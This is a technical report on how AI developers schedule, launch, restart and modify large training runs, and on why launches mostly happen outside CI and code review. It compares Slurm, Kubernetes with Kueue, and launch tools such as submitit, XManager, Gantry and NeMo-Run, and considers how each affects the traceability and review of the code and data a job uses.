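| Kubernetes | Keeps the record of nodes, pods and jobs |
| Kueue | Applies quotas and priorities, admits jobs and preempts them |
| Microsoft AI's own controllers | Maintain reservations, rack information and consistent quotas |
| Ray | Runs the distributed program inside an admitted job |
| Fleet-wide control plane | Shows operators what is happening across clusters |

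The company needs its own controllers largely because of its hardware. Its newer GPUs come in racks of 72 with very fast connections inside each rack, so the main pre-training job on 8,192 GPUs needed at least 114 racks. If small jobs from many teams each take part of a rack, a later large job can't get enough whole racks close together. The controllers therefore give each queue preferred racks, where its jobs go first. Microsoft AI has also turned on Kueue's reclaiming feature, which is off by default, so that a queue can take back racks that other queues have borrowed.

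Ray is an open-source system for running Python programs on many machines. After Kueue admits a job, Microsoft AI's software uses Ray to place and connect the job's processes. A pre-training job needs all its learners, the processes that update the model, to be available. An RL job also has inference servers, rollout workers and routers, each with different requirements.

Kueue's decision covers only the resources for the job as a whole. Ray can then start more processes inside the job, probably without another quota check as long as they fit within the GPUs the job already holds. In this respect, a Ray job is like an interactive allocation in Slurm.

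Each Microsoft AI site has several Kubernetes clusters, typically one per building, and the company designed large jobs to span more than one when necessary. The report describes the main pre-training run as using a single "logical cluster" at one site but doesn't specify whether that was one Kubernetes cluster or several.

Kubernetes roles apply to one cluster at a time, so a person starting a job that spans clusters needs either permission in each one or another system that submits the pieces on their behalf. That system would be an obvious place for a check on very large jobs, but Microsoft AI's account of scheduling doesn't explain how permissions work across clusters. The account also mentions "scheduler backends" in the plural, so Kueue may not be the only scheduler in use at Microsoft AI.

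### OpenAI's clusters in 2018 and 2021

OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) says that the company ran most of its experiments on Kubernetes but managed cloud machines directly for its largest workloads. By January 2021, OpenAI had a 7,500-node Kubernetes cluster and described this infrastructure as serving large models such as GPT-3.

Researchers at OpenAI had trouble getting all the capacity allocated to them, and Kubernetes lacked the sharing features of older schedulers. OpenAI's engineers therefore wrote a service called `team-resource-manager`. It read each team's allocation from a configuration, then marked the right number of nodes with that team's taint. A taint keeps pods off a node unless they carry a matching toleration.

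When a researcher submitted a job, the same service looked up the researcher's team and added the toleration for that team's nodes. Team membership therefore automatically gave researchers permission to launch jobs on the nodes allocated to their team. Anyone who could edit the configuration could presumably move nodes between teams, but OpenAI didn't say who had that access.

Low-priority pods could carry a toleration for any team's nodes. OpenAI wrote that this let teams borrow each other's capacity "without requiring heavyweight coordination". Kubernetes also had no all-or-nothing placement at the time, and after trying custom schedulers, OpenAI settled on a plugin that provided it.

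The 2021 account is good evidence of how OpenAI worked then, but not of how it works now. The company has since trained several generations of much larger models, and Kubernetes is gaining built-in versions of some features that OpenAI had to add. Even if OpenAI still uses Kubernetes, it could have replaced every component described here.

### Which developers use which scheduler

Some organisations run Slurm on top of Kubernetes. NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* attributes this to their years of investment in Slurm scripts, sharing policies and accounting. It also says Slurm schedules jobs on more than 65% of the systems in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The figure is weak evidence about AI companies, whose clusters may not be on the list.

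CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, sells a product called SUNK, short for "Slurm on Kubernetes". Researchers submit Slurm jobs as usual, while Kubernetes manages the machines and software underneath. *Why SUNK Redefines the AI Research Cluster for Production-Grade Training*, a CoreWeave marketing page, names IBM and the AI coding company Cursor as customers and quotes an employee of each. Its performance claims deserve some caution, but it is unlikely to be wrong about who the customers are.

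| Developer | Scheduler | Source | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | Kubernetes with Kueue | Its own technical report, 2026 | Strong evidence, tied to a named model |
| OpenAI | Kubernetes | Its own engineering posts, 2018 and 2021 | Strong for 2021, weak for today |
| Meta | Slurm | Its own study of two research clusters, 2024 | Strong for those clusters, weak for its largest runs |
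| IBM | Slurm on Kubernetes | Employee quoted by CoreWeave | Good evidence of use on thousands of GPUs, none on which models |
| Cursor | Slurm on Kubernetes | Employee quoted by CoreWeave | Good evidence of use, none on scale |

A company can use one scheduler for training, such as Slurm, and another, such as Kubernetes, for serving finished models to customers. A statement that a company "uses Kubernetes" is therefore weak evidence about how it starts training runs, unless the statement mentions training.

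Brian Belgodere, an IBM employee, says SUNK lets the company grant or revoke a researcher's access in under a minute. CoreWeave's software can also copy users from a company's login system. These features make it easy to remove someone who leaves, but they also mean a list of people with launch permission could be out of date within minutes.

Anyone auditing a system that runs Slurm on Kubernetes would need to check both. Slurm's limits apply to the researchers, but a Kubernetes administrator could probably change or restart Slurm's components without being on Slurm's list of privileged users.

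### How the result compares with Slurm

A researcher with a valid account and enough quota gets much the same result from either system. Each checks her identity and, depending on how administrators have configured it, her quota. The job starts when the hardware is free, and neither system requires a second person's approval by default.

Slurm and Kueue differ most in how they limit time. Slurm can cap how long a job runs and how many GPU-minutes a team uses over a period, while Kueue's quotas cap only what a team holds at one time. A 256-GPU job within its team's nominal quota could therefore run for months on a Kubernetes cluster, unless the organisation has added a time limit or a higher-priority job from the same team displaces it. The same job would have ended after seven days on Meta's research clusters.

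Like Slurm, Kubernetes lets an organisation add its own checks at submission. Kueue can also keep a job in the queue until an outside system clears it, which an organisation could use to require a colleague's approval.

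## Notebooks, personal scripts and the code a job runs

A scheduler runs whatever program a job request names, from shared storage or an image. How the code got there affects whether a colleague could have checked it before it ran, or could work out later what ran.

The code a job runs is *traceable* if people can identify it exactly after the job has started. It is *reviewed* if someone other than its author approved it beforehand. A launch tool, which builds and submits job requests for researchers, can make every job's code traceable even if nobody reviews it.

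Most such tools rely on Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. A Git repository contains a project's files and their history. A commit is a saved version, identified by a hash that Git calculates from the contents. Edits made since the last commit are uncommitted changes. Pushing copies commits to a server such as GitHub, where colleagues can see them. In most repositories, anyone with write access can push commits to their own branch without asking. Review usually comes later, when they propose to merge the branch into the main version.

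### Four sources of code

The simplest source of a job's code is a set of files in the user's home directory or a shared folder. As with `train.py` in the Slurm example, editing these files while the job is waiting changes what runs. Restarts probably make this worse, because if someone edits the training code during a three-week run and Slurm requeues the job after a hardware failure, the rest of the run uses the edited code.

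Some tools, such as the framework in *MLXP* (2024), prevent this by tying each job to one version of the code. *SnapBATCH*, a small replacement for the `sbatch` command, commits the user's edits to a new branch and copies that branch to a separate directory before it submits the job. The job then has a fixed version of the code with a commit hash, though the code's author may be the only person who has read it.

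A job can also run a function taken from a live Python session, even if the function was never saved in a source file. The launch tool serialises the function, converting it to a file that another Python process can load. With cloudpickle, a widely used serialisation library, this file contains the code of functions defined in a notebook or main script, but only the names of functions imported from other modules. The job loads those modules from disk when it starts, so it can run a function serialised on Monday with library code edited on Tuesday.

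Building a container image fixes the program and its software packages. The Kubernetes manifest in the previous section refers to its image by a tag, `trainer:12`, and unless the registry forbids it, someone could later attach that tag to a different image. Referring to the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, avoids this problem. Even then, the image may contain little information about where the code came from, because a researcher can build one on a laptop from uncommitted files.

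The fourth source is a named commit, which the job downloads from a repository. This is usually the easiest source to trace, but the commit often excludes the training data and any settings typed at launch.

### Launching from a notebook

A notebook is a document made of code cells that the user runs one at a time, in any order, with the results shown underneath. Jupyter is the most common notebook software. A cell can use a variable set by another cell that the user has since changed or deleted, so the saved notebook isn't always a reliable record of what ran.

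"Launching from a notebook" can mean running training code in a notebook, or only using the notebook software's interface to submit a job. *Scalability Evaluation of HPC Multi-GPU Training for ECG-based LLMs* (2025) describes the second. The researchers used Jupyter's browser interface on MeluXina, a supercomputer with 800 accelerators in its GPU partition. They started training by typing `sbatch` in a terminal inside that interface, and the batch script ran the training code from an ordinary Python file.

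The other method sends code from the notebook itself. *SubmitIt Offloading*, a tutorial from the Australian research computing platform MLeRP, shows how to do this with submitit, the Python tool that Meta's researchers use to submit Slurm jobs. The user sets the resources in one cell (the example asks for one GPU) and submits a function from the notebook to the queue. The same method works for larger jobs if the user's quota allows them. A large training library wouldn't fit comfortably in a notebook, but a single cell could import and start it.

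### Launch tools at Meta and Google DeepMind

According to Facebook AI Research's *submitit 1.5.3* (2025), the tool can submit "any function, even lambda and script-defined functions" (a lambda is a short function without a name). The project's description doesn't mention having to commit code first. submitit stores the function and the job's logs in a folder the user chooses, but this record of what ran doesn't include the imported modules.

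People use submitit mostly for convenience. Stevens, a researcher who used to submit jobs with shell scripts, complains that he had to write the scripts in a second language and keep editing them.

Google DeepMind's launch tool, XManager, packages code and sends it to one of several computing systems, including Borg, Google's internal cluster manager. In *XManager*, a talk for outsiders, Chen (2022) described the tool as designed for research, which he contrasted with the software engineering of real-world applications. His example launch script packages the directory it is in, then loops over two learning rates and two batch sizes to create four jobs.

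DeepMind's *XManager* packages the directory as it stands, so it would presumably include uncommitted changes, and nothing in Chen's example checks for them. According to its package page, XManager saves an experiment's metadata to a database when the experiment is created. Chen says XManager doesn't version datasets, so a later rerun may not use the same data. All of this describes the public version, and Google could have stricter checks in its internal version or in Borg.

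### Launch tools that use commits

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, runs experiments on a system called Beaker. Its launch tool for Beaker, Gantry, is stricter about uncommitted code. Ai2's *Gantry* documentation describes it as a tool for batch jobs "from a rapidly changing repository". A launch goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher commits her changes and pushes them to GitHub.
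2. She types `gantry run`, followed by the resources she wants and the command to run.
3. Gantry looks for uncommitted changes and stops if it finds any. It also stops if she has commits that she hasn't pushed, as Ai2's *Source code for gantry.git_utils* shows.
4. Gantry submits the job to Beaker. When the job starts, it downloads the repository at the chosen commit and runs the command.

According to Ai2's *Source code for gantry.launch*, the researcher can skip the check for uncommitted changes by using the `--allow-dirty` option or naming a commit explicitly. Either way, the job still downloads a committed version, without her uncommitted edits. The check mainly prevents her from running code that differs from what she sees on her screen.

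Gantry accepts commits from any branch, and its launch code has no step for another person's approval. The command can also contain a short program, and the researcher can upload extra files or choose a different image. Ai2 explains that Beaker stores datasets so that nobody can alter them, which makes it easier to trace a job's inputs. Beaker also offers interactive sessions, in which researchers can type commands without using Gantry.

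*Orz Run*, a public page of experiment notes from Ai2, contains two launch commands for jobs on four nodes with eight GPUs each. The commands use a different launch script, `mason.py`, and specify each job's priority ("urgent" for one and "high" for the other). Both jobs run programs from a folder called `playground`, a name that suggests experimental code, although a colleague may still have read it.

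NVIDIA's NeMo-Run can package the code from a chosen commit and leave out any later edits. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_run.core.packaging.git* (2024) includes a check that stops the launch if there are uncommitted changes, but the check is off by default. A researcher who fixes a bug and forgets to commit the fix could launch the version with the bug and get no warning. Users can also add files that aren't in the commit.

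| Tool | Code the job gets | Uncommitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| submitit | A function from the user's session, plus the modules it imports | Can run; the documentation mentions no check |
| XManager (public version, 2022) | A copy of a directory | Probably included; the example has no check |
| Gantry | A commit pushed to GitHub | Launch stops by default; edits don't reach the job |
| NeMo-Run's Git packager | A commit, plus any files the user adds | Left out, by default without a warning |

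Some organisations write their own launch tools. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes one that turns an experiment specification into Kubernetes workloads, submits the run and tracks its logs and metadata. Because the specification is written down, a colleague can review it, but the paper's description of the tool doesn't cover whether anyone does.

### Recording code with an experiment tracker

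An experiment tracker records a run's settings and results so that researchers can compare runs. The training program usually calls the tracker at startup. Weights & Biases is a popular commercial tracker that can also save information about the code.

Weights & Biases' documentation isn't consistent about what the tracker saves by default. *Save and diff code* says that it saves only the latest commit hash, but *Compare Code Across Runs* says that it has always saved uncommitted changes too, as a patch file. Another help page says that code saving is off by default for teams, and that the tracker creates patch files when users log code with uncommitted changes. An organisation that relies on these records would need to test its own settings.

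If the tracker has both the commit and the patch, it can recover the code quite well. Weights & Biases' *wandb restore* describes a command that checks out the commit and applies the patch. If the command can't find the original commit, it uses an earlier one from the shared repository, so the restored code may differ from what ran. For notebooks, the tracker can save the cells that the user ran in a session and their outputs, which helps when the notebook file no longer matches what happened.

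In *Reproducing W&B Runs*, Harvard's Kempner Institute advises its researchers to commit their changes before a launch, so that the commit hash the tracker records points to the right code. But researchers may not follow this advice, and they can leave the tracker out of their programs. The scheduler would then still have a record of the job, but not necessarily of the code.

ClearML, a competing product, records uncommitted changes and can also use them to start a job. According to an older answer on ClearML's help forum, the software downloads the repository to another machine, applies the user's uncommitted changes and then runs the program. The researcher's company can later identify every line of the code, even if only the researcher had seen those changes when the job started.

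### One override on a reviewed library

Suppose the language team reviews every change to its training library before merging it. The merged version includes `train.py`, a default learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a launcher file that requests 32 nodes, and a default path to the training data. That data has been filtered to remove text about making chemical weapons.

The team uses Hydra, an open-source tool for managing settings, which can submit Slurm jobs through submitit. Researchers can change a setting for one job by typing an override in the command. Scannell, in *Hydra submitit launcher*, gives a real example, `python train.py -m ++learning_rate=1e-3 ++batch_size=64`. In the imagined case, the researcher changes the data path instead:

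```
python train.py -m hydra/launcher=language_256 ++data.path=/shared/data/unfiltered
```

The job now trains on the unfiltered data.

| Part of the run | Where it comes from | Has a reviewer seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Merged version | Yes |
| Learning rate | Merged version | Yes |
| Request for 32 nodes | Merged launcher file | Yes |
| Data path | Typed at launch | No, the reviewer saw a different path |
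| The data itself | Shared storage | Not in the code review |
| Installed software packages | The cluster's environment | Only if a reviewed file fixes their versions |
| The combination of code, data and settings | The researcher | No |

The override doesn't change any file in the repository, so a check for uncommitted changes, such as Gantry's, wouldn't have stopped the researcher. Runs on the filtered and unfiltered data would have the same commit hash, even though the resulting models might have quite different capabilities.

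The job runs the reviewed training code only if the researcher hasn't edited her copy of the library. Hydra's *Submitit Launcher plugin* usually relies on a file system that the launching machine shares with the cluster, so an uncommitted edit to the library could reach the job.

An override of the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, would leave the same gap in the review. But people would probably notice a serious mistake in the learning rate sooner than they would notice training on the wrong data, which can produce an ordinary loss curve. If the researcher typed 3 × 10⁻² instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the updates would be about 100 times larger, and the loss curve would probably look wrong within hours.

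To make the override traceable, the team has to save the final settings along with the commit. It also has to record which version of the data the job used, because someone could replace the files at the same path. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends recording all of these automatically, along with the random seed, library versions and image identifier. A colleague could use this record to discover the unfiltered data the next day, but by then the job might already have used 6,144 GPU-hours (256 GPUs for 24 hours).

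The override would count as reviewed only if someone else approved the final settings before launch. Requiring that for every small experiment might be burdensome, since these are often run to test a change to the learning rate or the data. It would be easier to justify for the few jobs that use most of the compute.

Starting jobs from a CI system doesn't guarantee a code review either. Ai2's documentation includes a sample workflow that launches a one-GPU test job when someone proposes a change to the main version, so the job can run before any colleague has looked at the code.

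### How researchers work with notebooks and scripts

Several studies have examined how people use notebooks, mostly outside AI companies. *Eliciting Best Practices for Collaboration with Computational Notebooks* (2022) interviewed 22 people who worked on data-science projects, for about an hour each. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, and all had used notebooks for at least a year and a half. *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) observed scientists working on tasks of their own choosing for an hour, then interviewed them for 30 minutes, partly about how their work differed between notebooks and scripts.

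Other studies cover far more notebooks but don't observe the people who use them. *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) summarises several, including an analysis of 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and another of six million notebooks and two million data-science pipelines from companies. There is also a public collection of about 250,000 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions.

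We can't estimate from these numbers how many training jobs start from notebooks. A notebook on GitHub might be a homework exercise, and one that launches jobs inside an AI company would probably be private. A notebook's contents also don't show whether it submitted anything to a cluster, unless they include the launch command.

Small experiments are much better documented than frontier runs, the largest runs at the leading developers. The public examples of launch commands include a submitit job that adds two numbers, a one-GPU job started from a notebook and Ai2's 32-GPU jobs. These examples show what the tools allow, but a developer preparing to use thousands of GPUs for weeks has good reason to freeze the code and have several people check the settings. It is harder to tell from public evidence whether developers do this and whether their software requires it.

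## Why training runs are started outside continuous integration

When an engineer changes a website's code, CI software commonly blocks the change until the tests pass and a colleague approves it. Slurm and Kubernetes don't require these checks by default, and the public launch tools don't add them. Several explanations are plausible, from academic habit to the limits of CI services. Developers have said little about their reasons, so the evidence for each explanation comes from how the systems work and how people use them.

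### The two workflows side by side

Suppose an engineer at an online shop fixes a rounding error on the checkout page. She proposes the change, and the continuous integration (CI) system builds the site and runs a few hundred small tests in about ten minutes. A colleague reads the dozen lines that changed and approves them. A deployment system then puts the new version on a few servers first and the rest later. If customers start to see errors, the deployment system restores the old version.

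| | Change to a website | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| What someone submits | A few changed lines | Code, settings, data and a request for machines |
| Tests beforehand | Automatic, in minutes | Short trial jobs and smaller models, over days or weeks |
| Machines | A few at a time | Thousands at once |
| Duration | Minutes | Weeks |
| Evidence that it works | Tests pass and errors stay rare | The loss curve keeps falling as expected |
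| How to undo it | Restore the old version | Go back to a checkpoint and repeat the lost work |

A training run is much harder to test than a checkout page because the correct result isn't known in advance. Nobody knows exactly what the loss of a new model should be after 50,000 steps. Developers can estimate it by extrapolating from smaller models, but they can check the estimate only by training the large one.

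Training code itself often goes through CI. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, recommends running small automatic tests, which take seconds, whenever the code changes. They catch mistakes such as arrays of the wrong size or data that never reaches the GPU. The example in the notes comes from the code that trained OPT-175B, Meta's language model. The tests are meant to check that the parts of the job fit together, and they can't show that the model will be any good.

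Microsoft AI uses stricter tests. Its training software gives exactly repeatable results, so the tests can train a set of reference models and check that the loss and parameters match the earlier values. When engineers make a change that should alter these values, they record the new ones as the expected values.

CI can check the code that a training run uses without having any role in starting the run.

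### Habits from supercomputing

Universities and national laboratories ran shared clusters from the command line long before companies used such clusters to train language models. Slurm dates from about 2003, when it typically ran long scientific calculations. SkyPilot, which develops software for running AI jobs on different clouds, says that many researchers learned Slurm in graduate school and like how direct it is.

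According to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Meta adopted software from supercomputing for its research clusters partly because it was mature and needed little custom data-centre design. This helped Meta bring the clusters into use in a year and a half.

Kubernetes came out of Google in 2014 as a system for running web services, an area where CI is routine. If habits inherited from supercomputing were the main reason training runs are started outside CI, companies that train on Kubernetes might be expected to use CI for launches more often. But neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft AI's published account of training on Kubernetes describes a review before launch. This is weak evidence against that explanation because the accounts may leave things out, and because researchers take their habits with them when they change employers. Still, inherited habits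 probably explain why a launch takes one typed command better than they explain why companies have kept it that way.

### Time limits and thousands of processors

CI services are designed for short jobs. GitHub Actions, one of the most widely used, stops a job after six hours on GitHub's own machines, or after five days on machines that the customer provides. Microsoft AI's 510-hour pre-training run would have needed 85 consecutive six-hour jobs.

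CI services also lack all-at-once scheduling. They typically start each job as soon as a machine is free, which suits tests because each gives a useful result on its own. A training job needs all its machines before it can start, but if one code change starts 32 jobs, the service won't normally hold back the first 31 until the last has a machine.

Neither limit prevents a CI system from *launching* a run, though. An automated pipeline could run `sbatch` and finish in seconds, while Slurm waits for machines to become available. Ai2's sample workflow for test jobs works much like this. The limits therefore explain why nobody trains a large model on CI machines, but not why a person submits the job.

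A more serious mismatch is that a ten-minute test reveals less about a training run than about a website. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that keeps training jobs running at the Chinese technology company. The paper reports that some errors in training code escape small-scale tests because the tests can't reproduce production conditions.

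They also traced the causes of 92 incidents in one month, all in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. The incidents had three symptoms that are hard to diagnose: jobs that hung, illegal memory accesses and invalid numbers. People's code or configuration caused 47 of them, and faulty infrastructure caused the other 45. Most failures have a more obvious cause, so these aren't typical, but they show that plenty of mistakes in code reach very large jobs. That makes tests before launch less reassuring, but it is little reason to skip having a colleague review the code as well.

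### Thousands of experiments a day

The larger of Meta's two research clusters runs about 7,200 jobs a day. If a colleague reviewed each one for ten minutes, the reviews would take 1,200 hours a day, which is full-time work for 150 people. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months, or roughly 8,500 a day.

Many of these jobs don't finish. On Meta's larger cluster, 60% of jobs completed and 24% ended because the program returned an error. Probably only a minority of the completed experiments led to anything useful, though published figures don't show how many. Researchers run experiments because they can't tell in advance which ideas will work.

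A research team often has to train a model to find out whether a change is worth merging, whereas a web team merges a change because it already has good reason to think the change works. Microsoft AI, for example, first tries a proposed change on its scaling ladder of smaller models, and accepted changes become part of the next baseline. If it could train only from merged code, its researchers would have to merge ideas before testing them. They could ask for a review without merging, but a reviewer could say little about whether an untested idea would work.

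All this is a good reason to skip review for most jobs, but not for the largest. Meta could have exempted every job smaller than one server, more than 90% of its jobs, and still reviewed the jobs that used over 90% of GPU time.

### Debugging on live machines

Someone debugging a training job tries a fix, reads the next error and tries again, sometimes every few minutes. If each attempt had to wait for a reviewer, an afternoon's work could take a week. SkyPilot's developers say that interactive work is crucial for machine-learning research and that connecting a code editor to a running Kubernetes pod is painful. They develop a competing way to launch jobs, so they have an interest in making Kubernetes look awkward. But the need for interactive work is real, and Slurm's `salloc` command exists largely to meet it.

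Some problems appear only at full scale, so engineers have to debug large jobs as well as small ones. When Microsoft AI moved to a new model design and doubled its training job from 4,096 to 8,192 GPUs, the job went from running at 22% of the GPUs' peak speed to about 16%. Engineers brought it back up to 20% by finding and fixing bottlenecks, but they could do only part of this work on a few machines.

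Engineers may also change a job's settings while it runs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)*, engineers training Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models could turn on detailed diagnostics through live configuration changes, without a code release or a restart. Recording which parts of a job are slow is fairly harmless, but the example shows that people can change what a large job does without submitting anything to the scheduler.

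Interactive debugging is a convincing reason to give engineers free access to some machines, but a less convincing one for the main run. Once a team has finished debugging, it can freeze the code and ask someone to check it before the weeks of training begin.

### Whom review protects

Review before deployment protects customers from errors such as a bad change to a checkout page, which can reach them within minutes. A bad training job wastes GPU time and delays colleagues, but it usually produces a checkpoint that no customer will ever use, so a company may prefer to accept some bad jobs rather than slow everyone down with reviews.

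Microsoft AI's use of safety tests fits this explanation, because the binding check comes after training, when a model is getting closer to its users. To go forward, a candidate for internal release must reach a set score on every test in a fixed group and do no worse than the last accepted release. Experimental models face a lower threshold, and falling below it only triggers a warning.

Wan and colleagues likewise compare language-model training to a scientific experiment when they explain why engineers interrupt it so often. Neither source gives this as a reason for the lack of review before launch. The connection is an inference, but a plausible one, because reviews take time and companies tend to put them where a mistake would hurt customers.

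However, research and production are getting harder to distinguish. Microsoft AI treats a drop in training speed as a "production incident", even if the job is still running. Companies treat live services the same way, although this concerns reliability more than approval. In RL, a model may also run code and use tools during training, so a badly configured job could affect other systems before anyone has considered releasing the model.

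The number of experiments and the absence of customers probably explain why small jobs are started outside continuous integration. They don't explain why the largest runs are, because a company could review a few launches a week without disturbing most of its researchers. The difficulty with very large runs is that they usually have to be launched more than once.

### How often runs stop and restart

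Meta's figures are one failure every 7.9 hours on average for a 1,024-GPU job and a projected one every 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, the larger job would fail about every half hour instead.

The projection comes from a different calculation. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* counts the failures in all jobs above 128 GPUs and finds 6.5 per thousand node-days on the larger cluster. With eight GPUs per node, 16,384 GPUs are 2,048 nodes, which gives

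$$\frac{1}{2{,}048 \times 0.0065 \text{ per day}} \approx 0.075 \text{ days} \approx 1.8 \text{ hours}.$$

The same rate would give about 29 hours for a 1,024-GPU job, so the measured 7.9 hours looks unusually short. A few troublesome jobs could have lowered the average. At 131,072 GPUs, the projected interval is 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes.

One 1,024-GPU job at Meta lost a node and went back in the queue 35 times. Because the job had high priority, Slurm stopped other jobs 548 times to make room for it, affecting over 7,000 GPUs. One person's decision when submitting a job can therefore disrupt hundreds of colleagues' jobs later. Preemptions by restarting jobs accounted for 16% of all the work that cluster lost to hardware failures.

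Checkpoints limit the damage, but saving them too often also wastes time. A standard approximation for the best interval is

$$\Delta t = \sqrt{2 \times \text{time to save} \times \text{average time between failures}}.$$

If a checkpoint takes five minutes to save and the job fails every 108 minutes (1.8 hours), the best interval between checkpoints is about 33 minutes. A typical failure would then set the job back by roughly 16 minutes of repeated training, plus the restart time.

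Reports on individual runs show similar patterns:

| Run | GPUs | Period | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, Meta | 992 | About two months, 2021–22 | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones |
| Llama 3 405B, Meta | About 16,000 | 54 days | 466, of which 47 planned |
| ByteDance run, 2025 report | 1,000 | 10 days | 28 separate starts |
| ByteDance dense model, 2025 report | 9,600 | Three months | 175, of which 20 for code or data changes |
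| ByteDance mixture-of-experts model, 2025 report | 9,600 | One month | 125, of which 31 for code or data changes |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them.)

The OPT-175B figures come from *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). To restart the run manually, Meta's engineers paused it, tested the machines, removed any that looked faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint. Meta also published the logbook its on-call engineers kept during the run.

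By the time of Llama 3, Meta had automated most of this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and says that only three incidents needed significant manual work. Wan and colleagues say this run had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure is the 54-day period divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Unexpected interruptions came about every 3.1 hours.

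Microsoft AI reports 51 hours of overhead in its 2026 run, but not the number of restarts. The job spent 14 of those hours making no progress and 6.5 hours repeating steps after going back to a checkpoint. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from the job running more slowly than it should have.

How much of a training run is automated depends on the team as well as the year. The *Salamandra Technical Report (2025)* describes open models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, two of which trained for 36 and 49 days. Every time an error interrupted a run, someone had to submit a new job by hand. After the cluster opened to other users, that job also had to wait for free machines. Slurm's job dependencies can reduce this manual work, according to the report.

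### Changes to a run in progress

Engineers also alter runs while they are in progress. During the training of OPT-175B, the loss sometimes diverged, rising sharply instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues found that they could usually recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. They also reduced the cap on the size of the gradient, the signal used to compute each update, from 1.0 to 0.3. They briefly replaced the algorithm that computes the updates with a simpler one, but switched back when progress stalled. During the run, they moved to a newer version of Megatron, one of the libraries that the training code relied on.

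A reviewer couldn't have approved OPT-175B's learning-rate schedule in advance, because the engineers worked it out during the run. Later runs may need fewer adjustments of this kind. Llama 3's largest model had few loss spikes, and Meta didn't have to intervene to correct a divergence. But Meta did change the training data during the run. It increased the proportion of non-English text and mathematics, added newer web pages, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider low quality. These changes affect what a model can do, so a reviewer concerned with safety might care about them more than about the learning rate.

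Changes to code or data accounted for 9,582 training incidents at ByteDance over three months, 17.3% of the total. Wan and colleagues explain that engineers start a long run with a fairly basic version of the code and improve it during training. By the end, the dense model's run used its processors 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start, and the mixture-of-experts run 1.58 times. The engineers would have lost those gains if they had frozen the code on the first day.

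ByteRobust has a feature called hot update for making such changes:

1. An engineer submits new code for a job that is already running.
2. If the change is urgent, such as a bug fix, the software stops training at once. Otherwise it waits for the next failure, or for a set period such as 24 hours if nothing fails first.
3. The software restarts training with the new code on the same machines, and saves a record of the change in a database.
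4. Engineers may deliberately go back a few steps, to check that the new code reproduces the old loss curve exactly.
5. If training crashes and simpler remedies don't help, the software restores the earlier code. The team responsible examines its change while training continues.

This takes 46 to 65 seconds on 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs, compared with 454 to 768 seconds for requeuing the whole job. On 16,384 GPUs, it saves about 3,200 GPU-hours per change.

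### Approving a run and approving its jobs

Requiring a second person to approve every job, including restarts, would delay recovery from interruptions. If Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions had each waited 20 minutes for an approver, the run would have lost about 140 hours, or 11% of the 54 days. On 16,384 GPUs, that is 2.3 million GPU-hours. Most of the requests would have been to continue the same training after a hardware fault, so the approver would have learned very little from them. People who have to approve hundreds of identical requests, many of them at night, will probably stop reading them.

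It makes more sense to approve the run once and let its jobs restart freely, but the approval has to cover a particular version of the run. If it covers only the model's name, an on-call engineer could restart the job with different data without anyone else agreeing to it.

Changes are much rarer than failures. ByteDance's engineers made 20 changes in three months on the dense model and 31 in one month on the other model, which is at most about one a day. A colleague could review that many, and training can usually continue on the old code during the review, so the GPUs need not sit idle. Review is harder when the job has already stopped and needs an urgent fix, because every hour of waiting then wastes 9,600 GPU-hours.

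Software can help separate routine restarts from those that need a person's attention. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training (2025)* describes a system that, after a machine failure, restarts only the part of the RL job that updates the model. If the job fails on the first step after a start or restart, the system treats the cause as a lasting fault in a machine or the code and restarts the whole task. When the cause is a human mistake, engineers check the code or go back to an earlier version. This distinction is meant to prevent an endless loop of restarts, but a company could use a similar one to decide which restarts to review.

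A check at submission would also miss some changes. A hot update at ByteDance keeps the existing machines and containers, so the scheduler may never receive a new request. Microsoft AI's software can restart training inside a job that Kueue has already admitted. In both cases, a company would need to put the check in the training system itself.

### Launching from a pipeline

Few developers describe starting large runs from a pipeline or from merged configuration. ByteRobust comes fairly close, but it applies to runs that have already begun. Wan and colleagues present its hot update feature as a way to make continuous integration part of training. The process resembles deploying a website, in that engineers release a new version, watch for errors and go back to the old one if necessary.

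ByteDance gains speed and a good record of what code ran. In the two 9,600-GPU runs, going back to earlier code resolved 26 of the 300 incidents. But frequent changes also bring new faults into a run that was working. A feature for training on long texts led to several failures when engineers first deployed it. When a job crashes just after an update, it is hard to tell whether the code or a machine caused the crash. The code may also not be reviewed, because the published description of hot update has no step in which a second person approves a change beforehand.

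In a fuller version, the language team might keep one file for each large run, listing the code version, data version, settings and number of nodes. When someone merged a change to that file, a pipeline would submit the job. The researcher who wanted to train on unfiltered data would have to change the data path in the file, and a colleague would see the change before the job started. Fewer people would need permission to use the largest queue, because the pipeline would submit jobs under its own account.

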